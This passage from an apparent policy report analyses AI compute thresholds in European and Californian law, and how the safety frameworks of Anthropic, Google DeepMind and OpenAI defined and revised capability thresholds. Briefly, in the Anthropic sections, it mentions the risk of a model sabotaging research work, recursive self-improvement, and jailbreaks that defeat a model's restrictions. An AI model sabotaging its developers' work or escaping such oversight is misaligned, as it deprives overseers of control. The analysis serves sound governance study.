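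Suppose a developer plans 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If post-training adds 1%, the model stays well below the European threshold, but if post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds it. The developer may not know at the start of pre-training how much post-training it will do, because it has to experiment to learn how much reasoning training is worthwhile. However, Heim and Koessler's practical objection to counting post-training is still partly valid, because other companies fine-tune the same model many times and recalculating the total for every version would be a heavy burden.

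Some of the compute behind a model is used outside its own training run. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by having them imitate a much larger one, Behemoth. Microsoft trained phi-4 on synthetic data, and generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Developers also train separate reward models to grade answers during reasoning training. Epoch AI says that current rules leave out reward models entirely. That describes California's text, which does not mention them, better than the European guidelines, whose general rule includes all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

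A regulator with access to the records of a developer or its cloud provider can check a model's total training compute, but journalists, researchers and competitors usually cannot. In a survey that stops in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Ten others were speculative, including the one for GPT-4.1, which it placed above 10^25 FLOP without giving a figure.

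When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It tested the method on models with known training compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. An error of that size can misclassify a model near a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the European threshold.

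Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute disagree even more. Epoch AI's survey puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, while the forum contributor who described Kimi K2 implies between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 counts as a frontier model in California only under the second estimate. The third premise therefore holds only for officials who can demand records. Under the state laws, the public mostly has to rely on developers to say whether a model is covered.

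### How many models will cross the thresholds

Larger budgets push more models over a fixed threshold, even as better methods let capable models stay below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts with 90% intervals. The first two columns of counts are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

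| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result by another method. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

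Both forecasts date from the spring of 2025, before GPT-5, and extrapolate from years in which the best models kept getting larger. Their counts for 10^26 could be too high if developers stayed with smaller models for long. They could also be too low, because both forecasts use a database of notable models, which omits many lesser ones. The number of regulated models could differ from the forecasts too, because some models are never released in Europe or the United States and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose.

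Kumar and Manning also project 27 models above 10^27 by the end of 2028, close to their figure of 23 above 10^25 at the end of 2024. To keep the number of covered models roughly constant over those four years, a regulator would have to raise the threshold a hundredfold. To keep covering models of the same ability, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by 81 (3^4), even using the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, threefold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 8,000. No schedule of updates can serve both aims, so a legislature has to decide whether to watch the leading developers or everyone who can build a model of a certain strength.

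A relative threshold looks attractive for tracking the leading models. In the last column, the number of new models covered each year hardly changes, which would let a regulator plan its staffing. Kumar and Manning suggest a rule that would cover, in each three-month period, any new model within a factor of ten of the largest one that existed when the period began. If the regulator published the resulting threshold, developers would know whether the rule covered their models.

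A relative threshold depends heavily on one company's largest training run, though, and the largest run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have set the threshold at a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts among the state-of-the-art models of the period, used about 3.4 × 10^25 and would have been exempt. A relative threshold also stops covering older models as the largest runs grow, even if those models still have the capabilities that made them dangerous. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its distance from the frontier.

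### Computing after training

Running a finished model (inference) also takes computing power, but the state and European thresholds count only the computing used to make the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code also leave out inference.

Leaving out the compute used to run a model mattered little when models gave one quick answer to each question. A reasoning model can work for much longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it uses 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. This may make the model far more likely to solve a hard problem, but its training compute stays the same.

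Ansari suggests, without offering a measurement, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that compensates with more compute at inference. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

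Legislators could not fix this simply by adding inference compute to the total. A developer does not know before release how long its customers will run a model, and two customers can use the same model with compute budgets that differ by a factor of thousands. A threshold on total use would mostly identify popular models, including weak ones. A per-task threshold would depend on each customer's choices, which the developer cannot see once it has published the weights. Ansari instead examines controls at the point of use, such as monitoring by companies that run models for others, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

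Heavy inference is at least expensive. Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a great deal of it, they may be feasible only in large computing centers, which governments can monitor more easily than individual users. This advantage will shrink as prices fall. A developer could also deliberately exploit the gaps in these definitions to keep a capable model below a threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

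Most defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism but reply that compute only has to select the models that deserve a closer look. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a similar role for compute as an initial filter. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a threshold includes some harmless models, because tests will clear them.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published in the weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that critics of compute thresholds have no workable substitute. Judging every model by its abilities would require testing every model, and tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and too expensive for many start-ups, though large developers can afford them. Other early indicators are worse. For example, nobody can count a model's users before its release.

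This is a good argument for keeping the filter, but it doesn't address the models that the filter misses. Testing can clear a model that the threshold wrongly includes, but a model below the threshold may never be tested. The essay's own proposal shows how this can happen. It put the threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount people then expected for GPT-5, so that tests would apply to the next generation. Using the 10^27 figure for GPT-5, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would have been about 1.4 × 10^26. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 would have fallen below that midpoint.

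One remedy is to set the compute threshold low and make the first duties light. Heim and Koessler recommend that, other things being equal, stricter duties should go with a higher threshold. Existing laws do the reverse, since California's mostly requires disclosure and starts at 10^26, while the European Union's requires evaluation and risk reduction and starts at 10^25. The EU's lower threshold is workable because providers can rebut the presumption it creates, which California's law does not allow.

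The other remedy is to add a second criterion that can cover models below the compute threshold. The Transformer essay notes that some versions of SB 1047 also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It calls this "a bit of a fudge", and a developer might reasonably complain that it could not tell in advance whether it was covered. The European power to designate models serves the same purpose but leaves developers less uncertain, because the extra duties begin only after an official decision. Either approach would make it much easier to defend the compute threshold as a filter. The state laws contain neither, so they impose no frontier duties on developers for models that the threshold misses.

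### Regulating the developer instead

Another response is to regulate companies instead of classifying models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for this, with a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Epoch AI and its co-authors more briefly mention regulating organizations as a way to avoid arguments over what counts as training compute.

GPT-5 is good evidence for this approach. Its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its total development, including experiments, used more. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A spending threshold would have kept covering OpenAI, while a training compute threshold might have missed its flagship model. A spending threshold would also cover distilled models, reward models and synthetic data without anyone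 having to attribute the compute to a particular model. Many of the duties concern the company's conduct anyway, such as how well it protects its weights or whether employees can report dangers.

California's $500 million revenue test doesn't achieve this, because it cannot cover a company whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 operations. The July 2025 text of SB 53 came closer, because it also covered a large developer's smaller models.

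The main objection to an entity threshold is that developers with smaller budgets could also build dangerous models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, which they call optimistic, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so a run the size of Kimi K2's would cost about $2 million. Staff and experiments cost far more, but a company could still build such a model on a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. If efficiency keeps improving, both entity and compute thresholds will miss more of these developers.

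Spending is also harder to define than to verify. A search company may use the same researchers and chips for language models, advertising and translation, and someone must decide how much of their cost counts. A corporate group could stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, unless the law added their spending together, as California's does with affiliates' revenue. A small company can also make an open-weight model more dangerous without spending enough to be regulated itself.

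Even a law that chose which developers to cover entirely by company characteristics would need some test for models. If a covered developer must publish a safety report with each release, the law has to specify whether the requirement applies to a spelling corrector. It could exempt models that pose no material risk, but then the developer or an official would have to judge what each model can do.

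## Capability thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each write and apply their own definitions of capability thresholds, which they set out in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

### Safety levels and the first rewrite

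Version 1.0 sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis by GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

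Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. From then on, "ASL" meant only a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when each set applied. Anthropic replaced the broad misuse test with one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which a model would meet if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. The new test was narrower, but it was clearer to evaluators whom the model had to help and with what.

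Anthropic had been testing models for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Under version 2.0, passing this test became a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level before it understood the threat well, and no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

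Anthropic also loosened its testing rules. Version 1.0 required it to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or every three months, and to leave a sixfold buffer between a model that passed and the dangerous level. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer. Anthropic had just missed both requirements. In its notes on the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. It explains that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence. These explanations are reasonable, but an outside regulator might have kept the buffer and asked for better tests.

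### Claude Opus 4 and the rule-out standard

Version 2.0 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This rule-out standard treats a model as over a threshold unless tests show that it is not. Anthropic applied the standard on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

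One of Anthropic's tests shows why the answer was unclear. Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Whether that is "significant" help is a matter of judgment, and a good written plan is still a long way from a working weapon. Under a standard that required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model with its old safeguards while it kept studying the question. The rule-out standard requires stronger safeguards while the developer is uncertain, which gives it a reason to build more precise tests.

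The safeguards consisted of a deployment standard, which restricted what users could get the model to do, and a security standard, which protected the weights against theft. Eight days before the release, in version 2.2, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

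Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the standard no longer required protection against theft by any employee with access to the systems that process model weights. Those employees are the insiders best placed to steal a model. He accused Anthropic of weakening the standard at the last minute so that the company could meet it.

Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal the model's weights did not add much to the relevant risks. The CBRN threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's restrictions) than through a stolen copy. However, a single leak of stolen weights would be enough to give everyone an unguarded model. The argument therefore depends on such a leak being unlikely, and Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how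 likely it was.

Shortly before Opus 4, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, in version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025). It explained that capabilities do not come in neat levels, so it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic recorded the decision in the policy's changelog but mentioned only the new promise in its shorter public note on version 2.1.

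Version 2.1 also added thresholds beyond ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop CBRN weapons. This gave Anthropic only a partial defense, because it had originally promised to have the next level's tests ready in advance, and the new thresholds described dangerous abilities but were not tests for them.

### The end of the pledge to pause

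Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

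Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The current policy retains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research:

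- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

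If Anthropic and two competitors are all close to the threshold, and only one of the competitors is careful, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and can't show that all its competitors are safe. A unilateral pause would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation. Even a company that is ahead may struggle to find clear evidence of its lead, because developers keep their unreleased models secret.

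The argument for the old pledge was that it pressured Anthropic to finish its safeguards on time, and Anthropic considers this "forcing function" a success of the earlier policy. The company now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. It grades its own progress against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, though it could do so without a policy.

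### CB-1 and CB-2

The policy now has two weapons thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. "CB" stands for chemical and biological, since the current wording no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

CB-1 covers weapons that already exist. As in the 2024 threshold, a model must be able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but the weapons must now also have serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models that meet this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3.

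CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists at every stage from designing an agent to spreading it. According to the footnotes, "well-resourced" means, for example, having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed date, each new model would seem to add little because earlier ones had already made the work easier.

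The March 2025 threshold required only that a model "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state program. A model that halves the time such a program needs but cannot replace its chief scientist would probably have crossed that threshold. It does not meet the current definition of CB-2. However, CB-2 covers private groups as well as states. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again in version 3.3, in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", but did not explain in the changelog what the previous wording had missed.

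No laboratory can directly test whether a model has reached the CB-2 threshold, because that would mean asking a team to build a pandemic weapon. Evaluators instead have to test parts of the work and ask experts whether the results together show that the model has reached the threshold. Crossing it would have only a limited effect on security. Anthropic would extend ASL-3-level protections to more kinds of use, but security against the most capable governments appears only in its recommendations for the industry.

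### From automating a researcher to doubling progress

The threshold for AI research has changed most often. Version 2.1 split it in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it dramatically accelerated the growth of effective compute, to the point where one year brought as much growth as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was

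35^2 = 1,225

which it rounded to about 1,000-fold in a single year.

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer determine whether it had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

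Staff know the work better than any benchmark designer, but they have a financial interest in the answer and may misjudge how much their tools help them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial used older models, so it is evidence about how well people judge their own productivity, not about what Opus 4.6 could do.

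On a strict reading of the rule-out standard, this much doubt should have counted as crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic did not concede that the threshold applied, but it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both research thresholds. Under the current text, a model meets the threshold if it could substitute for *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which is a far higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. A dramatic acceleration in AI progress also meets the threshold if the automation of research is probably one of the causes. A separate threshold now covers models with enough access and skill to make serious sabotage plausible, which was the concern behind the sabotage report.

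The acceleration test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. Anthropic compares that rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that more acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

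Doubling means squaring the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. With a baseline of b and an acceleration of a, the gain in one year is b^a:

| Acceleration | Yearly gain from a ninefold baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 1.97 | 76-fold |
| 2 (threshold) | 81-fold |

Anthropic gives the ninefold figure only as an example. If it is realistic, the new test is much easier to meet than the old one, which required roughly 1,000-fold growth.

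The policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to human work and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the speed of the human work, the project takes three-quarters as long, so progress is a third faster. A survey in which staff report doing twice as much therefore does not show that progress has doubled.

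Anthropic rewrote the test again in version 3.4, in July 2026, to exclude a hypothetical case in which progress is steady or slowing but still twice as fast as it would have been without AI. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. The company admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### From Claude Opus 5.5 to the November determination

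Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the system card, the company estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. An estimate of "at least 1.5" does not exclude 2, so it could not have ruled the threshold out. But the current policy no longer depends on ruling out the threshold for automated research, which is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. In early November, the company still said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

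The difference matters because METR, which had access to the company's unpublished data, was less sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, that finding would have been enough to trigger the safeguards. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

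METR also estimated the acceleration as of October. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was a factor of 2 compared with a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

It is possible to accept METR's estimates and reach the opposite conclusion, depending on how one reads "the rate we'd expect" without AI. If this means the old rate of progress, a doubling meets the test. But Anthropic has also hired more people and bought more chips. Set the old rate at 1 and the current rate at 2, and suppose that the causes simply add up. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes supplied 20%, so the expected rate without AI is now 1.2. The threshold would then be twice that, or 2.4, and progress at 2 would fall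 short. More generally, if s is the current rate, the condition is

s ≥ 2 × (1 + 0.2 × (s − 1))

which works out to s of about 2.7, still inside METR's range. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.4 favors this stricter reading, because the hypothetical case it discusses compares actual progress with what would have happened without AI. The requirement that automation be a plausible cause favors the looser one, since it would be nearly redundant if the comparison had already removed the effects of hiring and chips.

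Outsiders can do little to settle the question. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

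On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

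Using expectations is sensible when the evidence lags behind the research, because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the models responsible for it already exist. However, nobody outside the company can check the forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The decision also exposed a gap in the policy. Its promises to delay and its strictest rule on outside review apply to "highly capable" models, and a model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. But a company can meet the acceleration test without any single model crossing the threshold. The promise about having a clear lead extends to models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November decision might trigger it, but only with clear evidence about competitors. The rule on outside review does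 not extend to such models. The policy is probably meant to count the models driving the acceleration as highly capable, but the text doesn't establish this.

Anthropic made a separate decision to slow down. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the postponement was proactive and not connected to any safety incident.

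### Google DeepMind's levels and alerts

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The first version covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model would reach one of the cyber levels if it enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks.

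The company tries to act before a model reaches these levels. It runs early warning evaluations with an "alert threshold", set below the critical level, so that a model should trigger the alert while there is still time to prepare. The necessary gap depends on how fast models improve. If L is the critical score, r the monthly improvement, i the months between tests and m the months needed to prepare safeguards, the alert should be no higher than

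A = L − r × (i + m)

If the critical score is 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, tests run every three months and preparation takes two months, the alert threshold should be 55. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, it should be 30. An acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic would make an unchanged alert threshold unsafe. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this by letting the company test more often or move the threshold.

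In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind found that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revision in the next few months might, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, set off the alert for CBRN weapons. Like a rule-out standard, an alert leads to action when there is uncertainty, but the action is preparation rather than the full safeguards.

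The critical levels themselves changed in February and September 2025. The two that are easiest to compare are:

| Version | Help with cyberattacks | Acceleration of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks | Could speed up progress in algorithms, for example threefold |
| February 2025 | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Can speed up, or has sped up, AI progress, for example twofold from 2020–2024 rates |
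| September 2025 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Has substantially sped up AI progress from historical rates |

The February changes made the levels more measurable and the research level easier to reach, but the September changes removed the numbers. A tenfold cost reduction is hard to estimate, but it gives evaluators the same quantity to argue about, whereas "severe scale" leaves more to the company's judgment. The September changes also replaced "can" with "has", so a model capable of doubling the pace of research would not reach the level until someone had used it that way. By contrast, an expected effect is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold.

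The September version introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models that reach the research levels.

### Do thresholds loosen as models approach them?

Critics such as Greenblatt charge that companies relax their rules when a model is about to make them expensive. The companies reply that they wrote the early rules before they understood the risks, and that a framework nobody may correct would be worse. OpenAI's levels have drawn the same dispute. Several of Anthropic's changes came close to an event that made them relevant:

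| Change | Nearby event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: autonomy no longer triggers ASL-3 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released October 22 | 7 days |
| March 31, 2025: promise to define the next level dropped | Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3 on May 22 | 52 days |
| May 14, 2025: more insiders excluded from the security standard | Same release | 8 days |
| February 24, 2026: test of replacing a junior researcher dropped | Anthropic's statement on February 10 that it was hard to rule out | 14 days |
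| July 8, 2026: acceleration test revised | Models of July 15, which METR thought might have crossed it | 7 days |

The timing is consistent with the accusation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies learn most about their thresholds when they test new models against them, so honest corrections would also cluster around releases. Better evidence would be whether a change altered the result for the model being tested, and whether the company had learned something that justified the change.

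The July 2026 revision probably changed nothing, because it excluded cases in which progress was steady or slowing, and the dispute over the July models was about progress that had sped up. The 2024 change to the autonomy test is also defensible, because models have since become far more autonomous and that level of autonomy has not proved to be the point at which they become dangerous.

The companies' reply is least convincing for the security change of May 2025. Anthropic could have made the same argument about jailbreaks and insider theft in October 2024, when it clarified which attackers the standard covered, and it cites no new evidence from the intervening seven months in its changelog. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to defend against theft by more of its own employees before releasing Opus 4, or delay the release. Of the changes discussed here, this one most clearly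 made compliance easier, though that doesn't prove a motive.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the research test that it was finding hardest to pass honestly. In the same document, it dropped its commitment to pause, under which failing that test would have had serious consequences. But it also began to require regular risk reports, which have let outsiders such as METR challenge its conclusions. GovAI's account of the policy's history and Anthropic's own explanation both describe dropping the pause as a deliberate change in approach rather than a clarification.

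Some evidence counts against the charge. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could have argued that the tests were inconclusive, and it declared the research threshold met in November 2026 even though it assessed its newest model as still below that threshold. A company interested only in avoiding its thresholds would have done neither. Google DeepMind announced alerts that it could have kept private. In these cases, however, the companies had already prepared for the resulting duties or could largely define them for themselves. Of the parts of Anthropic's policy, the obligation attached to the threshold has weakened most consistently, which makes it easier for the company to admit that a model has crossed one.

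Anthropic may revise its policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, before the November decision, the company was considering an update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Anthropic could address much of the suspicion by judging each model under the wording in force when that model's testing began.

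## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its changing levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. Under the beta, OpenAI rated how much risk a model posed with safeguards in place. Under version 2, it rates what the model can do and assesses the safeguards separately.

### From risk scores to capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) in four fields: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without help. Evaluators scored each model twice in each field, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release the model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every such score was high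 or lower.

A model might score high for CBRN weapons because it could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make one. If OpenAI then trained it to refuse such requests and it refused them when retested, its score could fall to medium and OpenAI could release it. But a model that refuses an evaluator may still help an attacker who tries harder. OpenAI later called this method of rescoring models "flawed".

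OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical levels because the lower levels had no practical role. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Adding safeguards does not lower a model's level. Similarly, the European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebutting its presumption.

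| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rates | Risk, with and without safeguards | Capability |
| To release a model | Risk with safeguards is medium or lower | From High upward, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| To continue development | Risk with safeguards is high or lower | At Critical, safeguards must also be sufficient during development |
| Tracked fields | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical, AI self-improvement |
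| When to test | Throughout training, including after every twofold rise in effective compute | Before each covered release, and during development if forecasts justify it |

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right safeguards for any level of danger. The criticism is fair, because although Version 2 has an appendix of possible safeguards and ways to test them, OpenAI describes the list as illustrative. The beta had a clearer pass mark, although it relied on a weaker test.

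The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group also decides unclear cases of which models the Framework covers. Version 2 covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, but does not define the term. The document is dated April 15, 2025. A day earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each "frontier model release", so its interpretation of that phrase also determines which findings the public sees. Version 2 does not use training compute to decide which models are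 covered. Compute matters only in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models covered by laws such as the EU's AI Act.

### Persuasion and autonomy

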